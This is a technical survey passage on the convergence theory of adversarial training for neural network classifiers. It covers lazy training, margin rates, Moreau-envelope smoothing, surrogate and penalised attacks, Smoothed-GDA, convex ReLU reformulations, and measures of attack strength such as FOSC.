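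Many of these runs were well outside the theorem's conditions. At $d=1{,}000$, the dimension was a tenth of $n^2$, and the initial step size of 0.1 was at least 100,000 times what the theorem permits. Wang and colleagues saw the same trends on MNIST with 100 images of the digits 0 and 1 and no label noise, where both the robust training loss and the robust test error went to zero. The theorem's conclusion therefore seems to hold under much weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least for easy two-class problems. The published curves average several runs, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether any individual step raised the loss.

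### Lazy training and its conflict with robustness

In lazy training, the weights of a very wide network barely move, so the network behaves like a linear model in its weights. The bound that needs no data assumptions is already useful in this regime, provided a robust network exists near the starting weights. Theorems about lazy adversarial training either assume that such a network exists or use assumptions about the data to prove that it does.

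According to Wang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2019) make this assumption. Gao and colleagues also modify training by projecting the weights back into a ball around their initial values. Mianjy and Arora add that Gao and colleagues' theorem needs a smooth activation and a width exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) covers ReLU networks and needs only polynomial width, but it relies on well-separated data. Li and Telgarsky (2023) prove a robust test guarantee for shallow networks trained with early stopping.

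Wang, Ullah, Mianjy and Arora object to this whole approach in *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022). Wang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, later described it as showing that Gao and colleagues' assumption of a nearby robust network is invalid and that the lazy regime itself conflicts with robustness.

A rough calculation shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the hidden weights start as independent standard normals, the output signs are random, the activation is ReLU and inputs have length 1. A typical starting score is then about 0.7 in size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. For a 784-pixel image that length is about 20, so moving the input by about 0.036 is enough to bring a typical score to zero.

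If the weights barely move, this sensitivity remains. To resist an attacker with radius 0.1, the network then needs scores of about 2 on 784-pixel images and about 27 on 224 by 224 colour images. Scores change by no more than the distance the weights travel, so that distance must grow roughly as $\sqrt d$. In the bound without data assumptions, the required width grows as the fourth power of that distance, so roughly as $d^2$.

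The calculation depends on the starting weights. If each unit has an identical partner with the opposite output sign, as in Wang and colleagues' set-up, the starting sensitivity cancels. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* proves that the robust training loss becomes small in the lazy regime, so its conditions cannot overlap with those of a correct impossibility theorem. Whether a lazy-training proof applies to a given case depends on its starting weights, its radius and how far it lets the weights move.

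### Reaching the radius and reaching the largest margin

A robust loss close to zero means that every training input is safe within the radius $\alpha$, but the classifier may still not have the largest possible margin, which training approaches much more slowly.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for ordinary training of a very small network. It has two ReLU units with biases and fixed output weights, and two training points, $-1$ and $+1$, with opposite labels. The safest decision boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Once the network labels both points correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step size makes each unit specialise in one point. The boundary is then at

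$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1,w_2$ are the hidden weights and $b_1,b_2$ the biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, so the boundary approaches 0 at the rate $1/\ln t$.

If the constant is 1, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the best position after about $22{,}000/\eta$ steps, and within 0.05 after about $485\text{ million}/\eta$ steps. In simulations with standard random starts, Smorodinsky and colleagues often found even slower convergence. They use the exponential loss but note that the argument extends to the logistic loss.

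Their theorem doesn't cover adversarial training, and it is not known whether training against an attacker would make this network converge faster. For linear models, adversarial training speeds up convergence only at first. In experiments by Charles and colleagues on synthetic data and on measurements of iris flowers, the classifier reached margin $\alpha$ quickly and then improved slowly. Feng and Paudice prove that under a max-norm attack, the weights approach the direction with the largest robust margin at the rate $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and that on some data they approach it no faster. This ratio is still 0.19 after a million steps.

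### How realistic are the assumptions?

| Setting | Data | Activation | Width | Radius | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Euclidean attack | margin $\gamma$ | none | none | below $\gamma$ | robust loss falls at every step after the first, at a rate of about $1/t$ |
| Linear, max-norm attack | separable under attack | none | none | small enough to keep the data separable | robust loss goes to zero but may keep rising on the way |
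| Network, data with a margin | margin $\gamma$ | leaky ReLU | any | below $\gamma$ | best iterate has a small robust error, ignoring narrow attacks |
| Network, noisy clusters | two clusters, $d$ far above $n^2$ | smoothed leaky ReLU, leaky ReLU or ReLU | at most exponential in $n$; for ReLU and leaky ReLU also at least of order $\ln n$ | up to the length of $\mu$ | robust loss never rises and goes to zero |
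| Network, lazy training | a robust network near the start, or well-separated data | smooth or ReLU | polynomial or exponential in $d$ | small enough for such a network to exist | small robust training loss |

The margin assumption is the easiest to test. Finding the linear classifier with the largest margin is a convex problem, so one can solve it before training and compare that margin with $\alpha$. For example, Charles and colleagues report a margin of about 1.22 between two of the iris species. But people mostly train networks on data that no linear classifier separates, and the theorem for leaky ReLU does not apply to such data.

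One can check the cluster assumption by comparing each training input's squared length with its inner products with the other inputs, as the proof does. Image data fail the assumption badly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so $n^2$ is about 800,000 times the dimension. Raw pixel values are also never negative, so two bright photographs are far from perpendicular. Wang and colleagues suggest that medical data fit better, since a study may have few patients and very many measurements for each.

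Lazy training requires a nearby robust network, and it is hard to check in advance that one exists without finding it. A trainer who has found one can directly use the bound that requires no data assumptions.

An experiment by Feng and Paudice suggests that, on real images, these assumptions have to control the attacker's switch to new adversarial examples after each step. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss, and tracked the largest curvature of the loss with the adversarial examples held fixed. In ordinary training this curvature usually climbed to about $2/\eta$, the limit in the descent lemma, and stayed near it. In adversarial training it climbed at first and then drifted down, in some runs to well below $2/\eta$. If the curvature stays below $2/\eta$ along the whole step, the loss on the old adversarial examples must fall,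 so any rise in the robust loss comes from the switch to new ones.

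## Replacing the loss or the attack with something smoother

An alternative to making assumptions about the data is to change the training method. DDi keeps the robust loss but chooses a better direction at a kink. Other methods replace the robust loss, the attack or the whole training problem with something without kinks, but a convergence proof for the replacement may imply little about the original loss.

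### Rounding off the kinks

Davis and Drusvyatskiy use the Moreau envelope only to measure the progress of ordinary subgradient steps. A trainer can also minimise the envelope itself. For a general smoothing parameter $\mu$, it is

$$M_\mu(W)=\min_U\Big(F_{\mathrm{rob}}(U)+\frac{1}{2\mu}\|U-W\|^2\Big).$$

The second term penalizes the distance between $U$ and $W$, and a larger $\mu$ weakens the penalty. For $|w|$, the best $u$ is 0 if $w$ is within $\mu$ of zero, and otherwise lies $\mu$ closer to zero than $w$. The envelope is therefore $w^2/(2\mu)$ for $|w|\le\mu$ and $|w|-\mu/2$ elsewhere. It replaces the corner with a parabola of width $2\mu$ and keeps the minimum at 0.

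The same rounding works for the robust loss if $\mu<1/\rho$, where $\rho=HC^2/\sqrt m$ is the weak convexity constant. The distance term then outweighs every downward bend, so there is a single minimiser $U$. If the weights move from $W$ to $W+D$, the old $U$ is still available, which gives

$$M_\mu(W+D)\ \le\ M_\mu(W)+\Big\langle\frac{W-U}{\mu},D\Big\rangle+\frac{\|D\|^2}{2\mu}.$$

This is the upper bound that the descent lemma needs and the robust loss lacks. The envelope also has a quadratic lower bound at $W$, because it is weakly convex with constant $\rho/(1-\mu\rho)$. Only one slope fits between the two quadratics, so the envelope has a gradient, and it is

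$$\nabla M_\mu(W)=\frac{W-U}{\mu}.$$

For $\mu\le1/(2\rho)$, the envelope is smooth with constant $1/\mu$. *Variable Smoothing for Weakly Convex Problems with Non-Euclidean Directions* (2026) calls this bound essential for a unique minimiser, but any $\mu$ below $1/\rho$ is enough. At $\mu=1/(2\rho)$, the envelope may bend downwards twice as sharply as the original loss, which matches the constant $2\rho$ in *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025).

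A gradient step of size $\eta\le\mu$ on the envelope moves $W$ a fraction $\eta/\mu$ of the way to $U$. If $U is exact, the step never raises the robust loss. The function $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(V)+\|V-W\|^2/(2\mu)$ is convex in $V$ and no higher at $U$ than at $W$, so it is at most $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)$ everywhere between them. Because the squared term is nonnegative, the same bound holds for $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(V)$. In the two-unit network at $(1,-1)$, with $\mu=\eta=0.1$, the envelope step is nearly the same as the step against the average of the two tied gradients, which lowered the robust loss.

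### What the envelope gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the envelope for the two-layer network. The envelope has the same global minimisers as the robust loss and lies at most $C^2\mu$ below it when $\mu\le1/(2\rho)$. If each $U$ is exact and the width is at least $H^2C^4\eta^2T^2$, some iterate satisfies

$$M_\mu(W_t)\ \le\ \min_W\Big(F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+\frac{2\|W-W_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big).$$

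The bound on the envelope $M_\mu(W_t)$ no longer has the $C^2\eta/2$ floor of plain adversarial training. The paper's theorem then adds $C^2\mu$ to turn it into a bound on the robust loss at $W_t$, which is no improvement over plain adversarial training because $\mu$ is at least $\eta$. But training also produces $U_t$, whose robust loss is at most $M_\mu(W_t)$, so keeping $U_t$ avoids the added term. Because the envelope falls at every step, the last $U_t$ satisfies the bound. The guarantee still requires a good network near the initialization.

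The larger gain is in the stability bound. Zhang and colleagues remove the $\eta\sqrt T$ term that the kinks cause, leaving a bound of order $C\eta T/n$. The constant can be as large as $4e^{4.5}$, or about 360. The table gives the full bounds for 10,000 steps with $\eta=0.01$, softplus units and $C=1$. A bound on test loss is useful only if it is below 1.

| Width and number of examples | Plain adversarial training | Envelope, exact $U$ |
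|---|---|---|
| 626 units, 10,000 examples | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 626 units, 1,000,000 examples | 9.0 | 0.036 |
| 62,600 units, 10,000 examples | 3.6 | 0.10 |

So the envelope does not rescue the original example with 626 units and 10,000 examples, but more data or more width now helps.

Training on the smoothed loss requires solving a min-max problem at every step. To find $U$, the trainer runs a subgradient method on the robust loss plus the distance penalty, with a fresh attack at each inner step. If the method stops within $\beta_{\mathrm{in}}$ of the inner problem's minimum, the training bound grows by $2\eta(T+1)\beta_{\mathrm{in}}/\mu$. After $N$ inner steps, $\beta_{\mathrm{in}}$ is of order $C^2\mu/N$. With $\eta=\mu=0.01$ and 10,000 outer steps, keeping the added term below 0.005 takes roughly 40,000 inner steps per outer step, ignoring constants, or 400 million attacks on every example.

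Taking fewer, larger steps reduces the computation. Ten steps with $\eta=\mu=10$ give the same distance term and need about 440,000 inner steps in total, which is still 44 times the computation of the plain run. Most of the optimisation then happens inside the inner problem, where individual steps can again raise the robust loss. A weak attack also loosens the bound more here, because an attack error can leave $\beta_{\mathrm{in}}$ as large as the error itself, and the bound multiplies $\beta_{\mathrm{in}}$ by about $2T$ when $\eta=\mu$.

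The inner problem is easier if the attacker chooses from a finite list of altered inputs. The robust loss is then a convex, piecewise linear function of smooth losses. *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization* cites methods for this case whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

### An earlier algorithm and its experiments

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* had already proposed ME-$\mathcal A$, a version that needs less computation. It takes some ordinary training steps on the robust loss plus the distance penalty, moves the penalty's centre part of the way towards the result, and repeats. Its stability bound for weakly convex losses requires step sizes for the centre that shrink like $1/t$. With step sizes of at most $0.01/t$, 10,000 exact steps can move the centre by at most $0.098\,C$ in total. Zhang and colleagues can use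 a constant step size because the loss of a wide two-layer network is nearly convex.

In a toy problem with a kinked loss, the gap between training and test loss vanished as the amount of data grew for ME-$\mathcal A$, but not for stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, ME-$\mathcal A$ prevented robust overfitting. It raised accuracy under a standard suite of four attacks from 50.8% to 51.7% with the usual robust loss, and from 51.9% to 55.2% with TRADES, a loss that also rewards accuracy on unaltered images.

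However, the improvement may not come from the envelope. Averaging the weights over the run, which is the limit of ME-$\mathcal A$ as the distance penalty goes to zero, reached comparable accuracy. Moving the centre all the way to $U$ at each step, which is gradient descent on the envelope with $\eta=\mu$, performed much like standard training.

### Attacks that change gradually

Another option is to change the attack so that its output doesn't jump. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, shrink the perturbation wherever the loss is nearly flat in the input. If $\delta$ is the worst perturbation and $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input, their surrogate attack uses

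$$\delta_\xi=\frac{\|q\|}{\sqrt{\|q\|^2+\xi^2}}\ \delta .$$

In the linear model with logistic loss, the worst perturbation $-y\alpha w/\|w\|$ flips direction as $w$ passes through zero. The surrogate is about $-y\alpha w/\sqrt{\|w\|^2+4\xi^2}$, so it shrinks to zero as $w$ approaches zero and grows again on the other side. With a smaller $\xi$, the surrogate follows the true attack more closely, but gradient descent needs more, smaller steps.

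For linear regression with squared loss and Gaussian data, Xing and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss falls at every step, with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. If $\xi$ shrinks at a suitable rate, training reaches the lowest possible robust test loss in the limit. They extend this limiting result to two-layer networks in lazy training with tiny starting weights, but the data still come from a linear model, and the network only matches the linear model's robust loss. In a simulation with radius 3, the loss fluctuated under the true attack and fell smoothly with $\xi=0.05$. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gave slightly higher accuracy under attack and much higher accuracy on unaltered images.

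In the two-unit network, the surrogate attack removes the kink but can stop training at bad weights. At the original input 0, the gradient $q$ is proportional to $w_1+w_2$, so it vanishes exactly on the line where the inputs $+1$ and $-1$ tie. The surrogate then returns the original input, where the weight gradient is zero. Training that starts at $(5,-5)$ therefore stays there for any $\xi$, although the robust loss is 3.57 there and its minimum is 1.299. In other networks, the loss may be steep at the original input when two distant inputs tie, and the surrogate then still jumps between them.

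*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) replaces the fixed radius with a charge for distance. With a squared Euclidean charge, the penalised loss on one example is

$$r_\gamma(W)=\max_{\tilde x}\Big(\ell\big(yf(\tilde x;W)\big)-\frac\gamma2\|\tilde x-x\|^2\Big).$$

If the loss has upward curvature of at most $L_x$ in the input, and $\gamma>L_x$, the bracket is strongly concave, with downward curvature of at least $\gamma-L_x$ in every direction. It then has a single maximiser, so the penalised loss has an ordinary gradient by Danskin's theorem. As the weights change, the maximiser moves at a rate of at most $K/(\gamma-L_x)$, where $K$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. By Kanai and colleagues' rule for worst inputs that move with the weights, the penalised loss is smooth with constant $L+K^2/(\gamma-L_x)$, so the descent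 lemma applies.

For the two-layer network, the Hessian calculation with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged gives

$$L_x\le\|W\|^2\Big(\frac14+\frac{H}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

So a fixed $\gamma$ is enough only while the weights stay bounded. The penalised loss does limit the original one, because an attacker with radius $\alpha$ never pays more than $\gamma\alpha^2/2$:

$$r(W)\le r_\gamma(W)+\frac{\gamma\alpha^2}{2}.$$

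In the earlier example with balanced output weights, a loss of 0.01 required weights of norm at least 4.6. With weights that large and 626 softplus units, this argument needs a $\gamma$ of at least 5.5. A penalised loss of 0.01 then guarantees a robust loss of at most about 0.04 at radius 0.1. At radius 0.5 the bound rises to 0.70, which is worse than the loss at a score of zero. The method in the 2017 paper has this limitation by design, since the strong concavity holds only if the required robustness is not too great, and the trainer gives up a prescribed amount of robustness to get it.

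Entropic smoothing replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. For two allowed inputs with losses $g_1$ and $g_2$, it uses $\tau\ln\big(\tfrac12e^{g_1/\tau}+\tfrac12e^{g_2/\tau}\big)$, which is at most $\tau\ln2$ below the larger loss. When the losses are equal, its gradient is the average of their gradients, which gives a descent direction in the two-unit network. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025) studies a related problem, where the attacker alters the whole data distribution. For weakly convex losses, it proves a bound on convergence to near-stationary points of the original objective. Smoothing at level $\tau$ adds an error of order $\tau|\ln\tau|$, so $\tau$ must shrink during training.

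### Updating the weights and the attack together

The envelope method is expensive because it solves an inner problem at every step. Gradient descent-ascent, or GDA, goes to the other extreme and takes one descent step on the weights and one ascent step on the attack in turn. With constant step sizes it can circle forever, even on simple problems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, stabilise it with a slowly moving centre $Z$. Each iteration of their Smoothed-GDA does the following:

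1. Take a descent step in $W$ on the current loss plus $\frac p2\|W-Z\|^2$.
2. Take an ascent step in the attacker's variable and return it to the allowed set.
3. Move $Z$ a small fraction of the way towards $W$.

It is an approximate envelope method with $\mu=1/p$ and one inner step. It takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations to reach weights and an attack at which both players' gradients are at most $\varepsilon$.

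Small gradients for both players do not always mean that the weights are nearly stationary for the robust loss. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, work out the exact rates for reaching each of these two goals. For the robust loss, GDA with a much larger step size for the attacker needs order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ iterations, and Smoothed-GDA needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Adding a small quadratic penalty on the attacker's variable to plain GDA doesn't improve on $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Their new method combines the penalty with the moving centre and needs only $\varepsilon^{-3}$ iterations to make both gradients small, but still $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for the robust loss. Plain adversarial training with a perfect attack also scales as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but each iteration of the new method takes only one attack step.

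All these rates assume that the loss is concave in the attacker's variable, so that gradient ascent leads to the worst input. A neural network's loss generally isn't concave in the input, and in the two-unit network it is convex. At the weights $(1,-1)$ and the input 0, the gradients with respect to the weights and the input are both zero. Smoothed-GDA started there with $Z=W$ never moves, although the robust loss has a descent direction.

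The attacker's problem becomes concave if the attacker chooses probabilities over a finite list of altered inputs and the loss is averaged under those probabilities. The average loss is linear in the probabilities, hence concave, and its maximum equals the loss at the worst input on the list. In the two-unit network, the list $\{-1,+1\}$ is enough.

A list of attacks only approximates a ball of perturbations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues call the original problem difficult to solve directly, and their MNIST experiment uses a list of attacked images, one aimed at each digit. These images change with the weights, so the list isn't fixed. At radius 0.4, the network classified 94.5% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack, compared with 94.2% for an earlier method on the same approximate problem. The training loss fell below 0.2 in 5 passes through the data instead of more than 14.

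*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) assumes an extended Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property in place of concavity. The usual form of such a condition bounds how far the loss is below its maximum, using the size of the attacker's gradient. The two-unit network violates that form because at $(1,-1)$ the gradient is zero at the input 0, while the loss there is 0.126 below its maximum.

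### A convex problem for ReLU networks

None of the guarantees based on weak convexity covers ReLU. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) avoids gradient descent on the hidden weights. It builds on work by Pilanci and Ergen, who rewrote ordinary training with a penalty on the squared weights of both layers as a convex problem. If we fix which training examples switch a ReLU unit on, the unit's output is linear in its weights. The convex problem has a separate set of weights for every possible on-off pattern, with constraints that keep each set consistent with its pattern. For ordinary training of a wide enough network, it has the same minimum as the original problem.

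Under attack, a unit could switch on or off as the input moves, and the linear formula would then be wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore require each unit to keep its pattern at every allowed input. Under a max-norm attack of radius $\alpha$, a unit with weights $v$ must satisfy

$$|\langle v,x_k\rangle|\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_j|v_j|\qquad\text{for every training input }x_k,$$

with the sign that its pattern prescribes. The score is then linear in the perturbation, so the worst input has a formula and the min-max problem becomes an ordinary convex one. An earlier version, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, covered other losses. The 2022 paper adds binary cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss with the score doubled.

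The convex problem excludes every network with a unit that switches inside a perturbation set, so its minimum is only an upper bound on the original problem's minimum, and the gap can be large. For example, the data might be two one-dimensional inputs, 0 and 3, both labelled $+1$, with $\alpha=1$ and a negligible weight penalty. One ReLU unit with a large positive weight brings the average robust loss close to $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.347$. In the convex problem, the input 0 forces every unit's weights to zero, and the loss is 0.693.

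The other obstacle is its size, since there may be up to $2^n$ activation patterns under attack for $n$ training examples. When the attack radius is small, Bai and colleagues expect roughly as many patterns as in ordinary training, where the limit is $2r(e(n-1)/r)^r$ for data of rank $r$. With 100 examples and rank 10, that limit is about $4\times10^{15}$.

They therefore sample patterns at random. With 100 examples, sampling about 2,070 patterns gives 90% confidence that one more random pattern would have at most a 10% chance of lowering the minimum. This guarantee does not bound how far that minimum is from the minimum over all patterns. In a test of ordinary training on 40 points in the plane, 128 patterns gave consistently low losses, although the upper limit on the number of patterns was 11,239. Even with sampled patterns, every solution corresponds to a network whose robust loss, including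 the weight penalty, is no higher than the convex objective, so the upper bound under attack still holds.

### Original loss or substitute

| Method | Does the guarantee concern the original robust loss? |
|---|---|
| Moreau envelope | Yes: the minimisers are the same, and the robust loss at $U$ is at most the envelope's value |
| Surrogate attack | No, except in the limit of growing data and shrinking $\xi$, for data from a linear model |
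| Penalised attack | No, but adding $\gamma\alpha^2/2$ gives an upper bound on it |
| Entropic smoothing | Yes, for near-stationary points in the related distributional problem, if the smoothing shrinks |
| Smoothed-GDA | Yes for a fixed finite list of perturbed inputs; for a ball, only for the approximation that a fixed list provides |
| Convex reformulation | No, but its value is an upper bound for the network it returns |

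## Checking a real training run

In practice, a trainer cannot compute the robust loss of a network. The attack may miss the worst inputs, so the recorded loss may be lower than the robust loss, and it can fall while the robust loss rises. If the recorded loss rises or stalls, the cause may be a kink, a failing attack or a more ordinary problem, such as too large a step size.

### How a weak attack hides a rising loss

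In the two-unit network, suppose the attack always starts at the input 0.5 and moves in whichever direction raises the loss. At $w=(1,-1)$ it ends at $+1$, one of the two worst inputs. With $\eta=0.1$ it still ends at $+1$ through the next eight steps, and the recorded loss falls steadily from 1.425 to 1.301. Over the same steps, the loss at $-1$, which is the true robust loss, climbs to 1.518. After the ninth step the attack ends at $-1$, and the recorded loss jumps to 1.529.

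The attack fails because $+1$ is a local maximum of the loss. Random starting points help. After the eighth step, about three in four would lead to $-1$, and five independent starts would all miss it about once in 800 tries.

Suppose the attack always comes within $\beta$ of the highest loss, as in the bounds of Zhang and colleagues. Then the true change in robust loss over any stretch of training differs from the recorded change by at most $\beta$, so a recorded fall of more than $\beta$ is a real fall, but a smaller one may not be. In the example, the attack's shortfall reached 0.217, so $\beta$ must be at least that large, and the recorded fall of 0.124 is too small to guarantee a real one.

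The trainer usually doesn't know $\beta$. The increase in measured loss when a stronger attack is run on the same weights gives a lower bound on it. An upper bound requires a method that bounds the loss over the whole perturbation set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes several such methods, but making the bounds tight with a reasonable amount of computation is still a research problem.

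A suboptimal adversarial example can also stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with one weight $\theta$, a ReLU, squared loss and an attacker who picks an input between $-1$ and 1:

$$\max_{-1\le \tilde x\le 1}\ \max(\theta\tilde x,0)^2 .$$

The maximum equals $\theta^2$, so this robust loss is smooth and convex, and gradient descent with a perfect attack would work. But at $\theta=1$ the loss is flat at the input 0. An attack that starts there stays there, and the weight gradient at that input is zero. The recorded loss is 0 and training appears to have finished, but the robust loss is still 1. An attack that starts from a negative input also gets stuck, because the ReLU is flat there too, so a single random start fails half the time.

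### Measuring how far an attack has got

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a score for each adversarial example, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC. For a max-norm attack of radius $\alpha$ that has returned $\tilde x$, with $q$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $\tilde x$, it is

$$s(\tilde x)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\langle x'-\tilde x,\,q\rangle=\alpha\|q\|_1-\langle\tilde x-x,\,q\rangle .$$

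This is how much more the attacker could raise the loss if the loss were linear in the input. It is zero if the gradient is zero or if $\tilde x$ is at the corner of the perturbation set that the gradient points toward. Computing it takes one gradient evaluation.

If the loss is concave in the input, its graph lies on or below its tangent plane at $\tilde x$, so $s(\tilde x)$ is an upper bound on the attack error. Without concavity, $s(\tilde x)$ is not guaranteed to bound the error. In the two-unit example, FOSC is exactly zero at the input $+1$, although the loss there is 0.217 below the maximum. FOSC is also zero at the flat point in the example of Liang and colleagues.

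The convergence theorem that uses FOSC assumes more than concavity. The loss must curve downwards in the input at a rate of at least $\mu>0$ across the whole perturbation set, and its gradients must change at bounded rates. If every adversarial example has a FOSC of at most $\delta$, and the step size is suitable, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L'\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2K^2\delta}{\mu}.$$

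Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the batch gradients, $\Delta$ is the initial loss minus the minimum, $L'$ is the smoothness constant of the robust loss, and $K$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The last term comes from the attack. Under the curvature assumption, an adversarial example with a FOSC of at most $\delta$ lies within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the worst input, so the gradient used for training is off by at most $K\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$. Training longer does not reduce this bound.

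The curvature assumption removes both difficulties of a real run, because the attack cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum and, as Xiao and colleagues note, the robust loss becomes smooth. Even a linear classifier violates the assumption, because its logistic loss is convex in the input. Wang, Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by citing work on distributional robustness. That work uses a penalised attack, so the theorem fits that kind of attack better than one with a fixed radius.

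FOSC is more useful as a measurement than in its theorem. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), adversarial examples with a lower FOSC had higher losses and fooled the network more often. When Wang, Ma and colleagues varied the attack's step size, the training losses looked almost the same, but the runs with FOSC values closest to zero produced the most robust networks. In a standard run, fewer than 30% of the adversarial examples from late in training had a FOSC below 0.1.

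They also used the score to stop the attack sooner at the start of training and run it closer to convergence later. Accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 40.0% to 42.4% in a small network and from 45.8% to 48.7% in a large one. Under a different attack, the large network gained only half a percentage point.

### A guarantee for the attack itself

Mianjy and Arora prove that projected gradient ascent on their reflected loss works for a two-layer leaky ReLU network, without assuming that the ordinary loss is concave in the input. Suppose some allowed input has a signed score $z^*$ of at most $-2\alpha(1-b)\|W\|$, where $b$ is again the activation's smaller slope. With attack steps of size $\eta_a\le1/\|W\|^2$, the best input among the first $N$ then has a score $z$ that satisfies

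$$\ln(1+e^{z})\ \le\ 2\ln\!\big(1+e^{z^*/2}\big)+\frac{\alpha^2}{\eta_a N}.$$

The proof tracks the distance between the current input and the successful one, just as the convergence proof for the weights tracks the distance to a good network. The theorem restates this inequality in terms of the slopes of the logistic loss, which makes it somewhat weaker.

With weights of norm 10, $\alpha=0.1$, $b=0.1$ and a worst score of $-5$, the attack is guaranteed to find an input with a score of $-1.6$ or lower after 40 steps of size 0.01. The network mislabels that input, but the logistic loss there may be as low as 1.79, while the maximum is 5.01. The guarantee therefore shows that the attack fools the network but not that the attack's error $\beta$ is small, so it can't be used in the bounds of Zhang and colleagues.

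In experiments, the reflected loss matters most on networks that were not trained against attacks. Mianjy and Arora trained an ordinary network to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 1 and attacked it within a Euclidean radius of 2. The attack produced an error rate of 0.3% with the usual loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. On a network trained against the usual-loss attack, the error rates were 0.2% and 3.4%.

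### More steps are not always a stronger attack

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence about attack error on larger networks. It reports results from testing the same trained networks with several attacks. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks mislabeled under each attack after standard adversarial training.

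| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.4 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack used in training (50 or 10 steps) | 8.6 | 55.0 |
| The same kind of attack with 100 steps | 10.9 | 55.0 |
| A version that adapts its own step size | 15.2 | 57.3 |
| Random search without gradients | 19.6 | 50.6 |

On MNIST, the attack used in training missed more than half of the errors that random search found. On CIFAR-10, running the attack for ten times as many steps did not change the measured error, but adapting the step size raised it by more than two points. When the measured error stops changing with more steps, the attack may only have reached its limit.

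The number of steps an attack needs also varies from image to image. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from a standard test suite far beyond their default step limits, on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The default limits usually stopped the search too early, and even 500 or 1,000 steps were sometimes too few. Their own solver stops when the search meets tolerances for stationarity and for staying inside the perturbation set, and it flags searches that end without meeting them. These checks can't detect when a search has converged to a local maximum below the global one.

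### What the experiments say about kinks

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of kinks. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several radii, then shifted the trained weights by equal amounts in opposite directions. The adversarial perturbations at the two ends pointed in clearly different directions when the shift was along the direction of greatest curvature, but stayed similar when it was along a random direction.

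This shows that the worst inputs can change a lot over a modest distance in weight space, but they could be moving quickly but continuously rather than jumping. Distinguishing the two would require shrinking the weight shift towards zero. The similarity would return to the level that random restarts give at unchanged weights only if the inputs moved continuously.

At larger radii, the batch gradients were smaller early in training, and the weights stayed near their starting values for longer. By the end, the gradients were close to zero in ordinary training and larger at larger radii. Kinks in the loss could explain this, since gradients need not shrink near them, but so could a smooth loss that the network has not managed to fit, because gradients on single batches also remain large there.

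In the paper's theory, the root-mean-square of such leftover gradients is at most $4K\alpha$ in the long run, given a small enough step size and full-batch training. Liu and colleagues also bound the share of steps with a gradient above $\gamma K\alpha$ by $4/(\gamma^2-2\gamma+4)$. Their own inequality supports only the weaker bound $4/(\gamma-2)^2$, which is uninformative unless $\gamma$ exceeds 4. Either way, the limit on the gradients grows with the radius, but an upper limit doesn't prove that gradients persist.

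Liu and colleagues also found sharper minima at larger radii, judging sharpness by the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. This seems to conflict with the downward drift in curvature that Feng and Paudice reported in November 2026, but Liu and colleagues compared finished networks and trained them with small batches and cross-entropy, the many-class form of the logistic loss, instead of full batches and squared loss. Cross-entropy flattens out as it approaches zero. Ordinary training gets close to zero more easily than robust training does, which may explain why its minima looked flatter in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues.

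Both studies compute the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, so neither curvature measurement includes the kinks. When Feng and Paudice replaced the attack with small random perturbations, the curvature behaved as in ordinary training, which shows that the drift comes from the attack and not merely from inputs that change at every step. They also prove a similar effect in a two-parameter toy model, where the final curvature is close to $2/\eta$ without an attack and of order $\eta+\alpha^2$ with one. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the curvature is about 200 without the attack and of order 0.02 with it.

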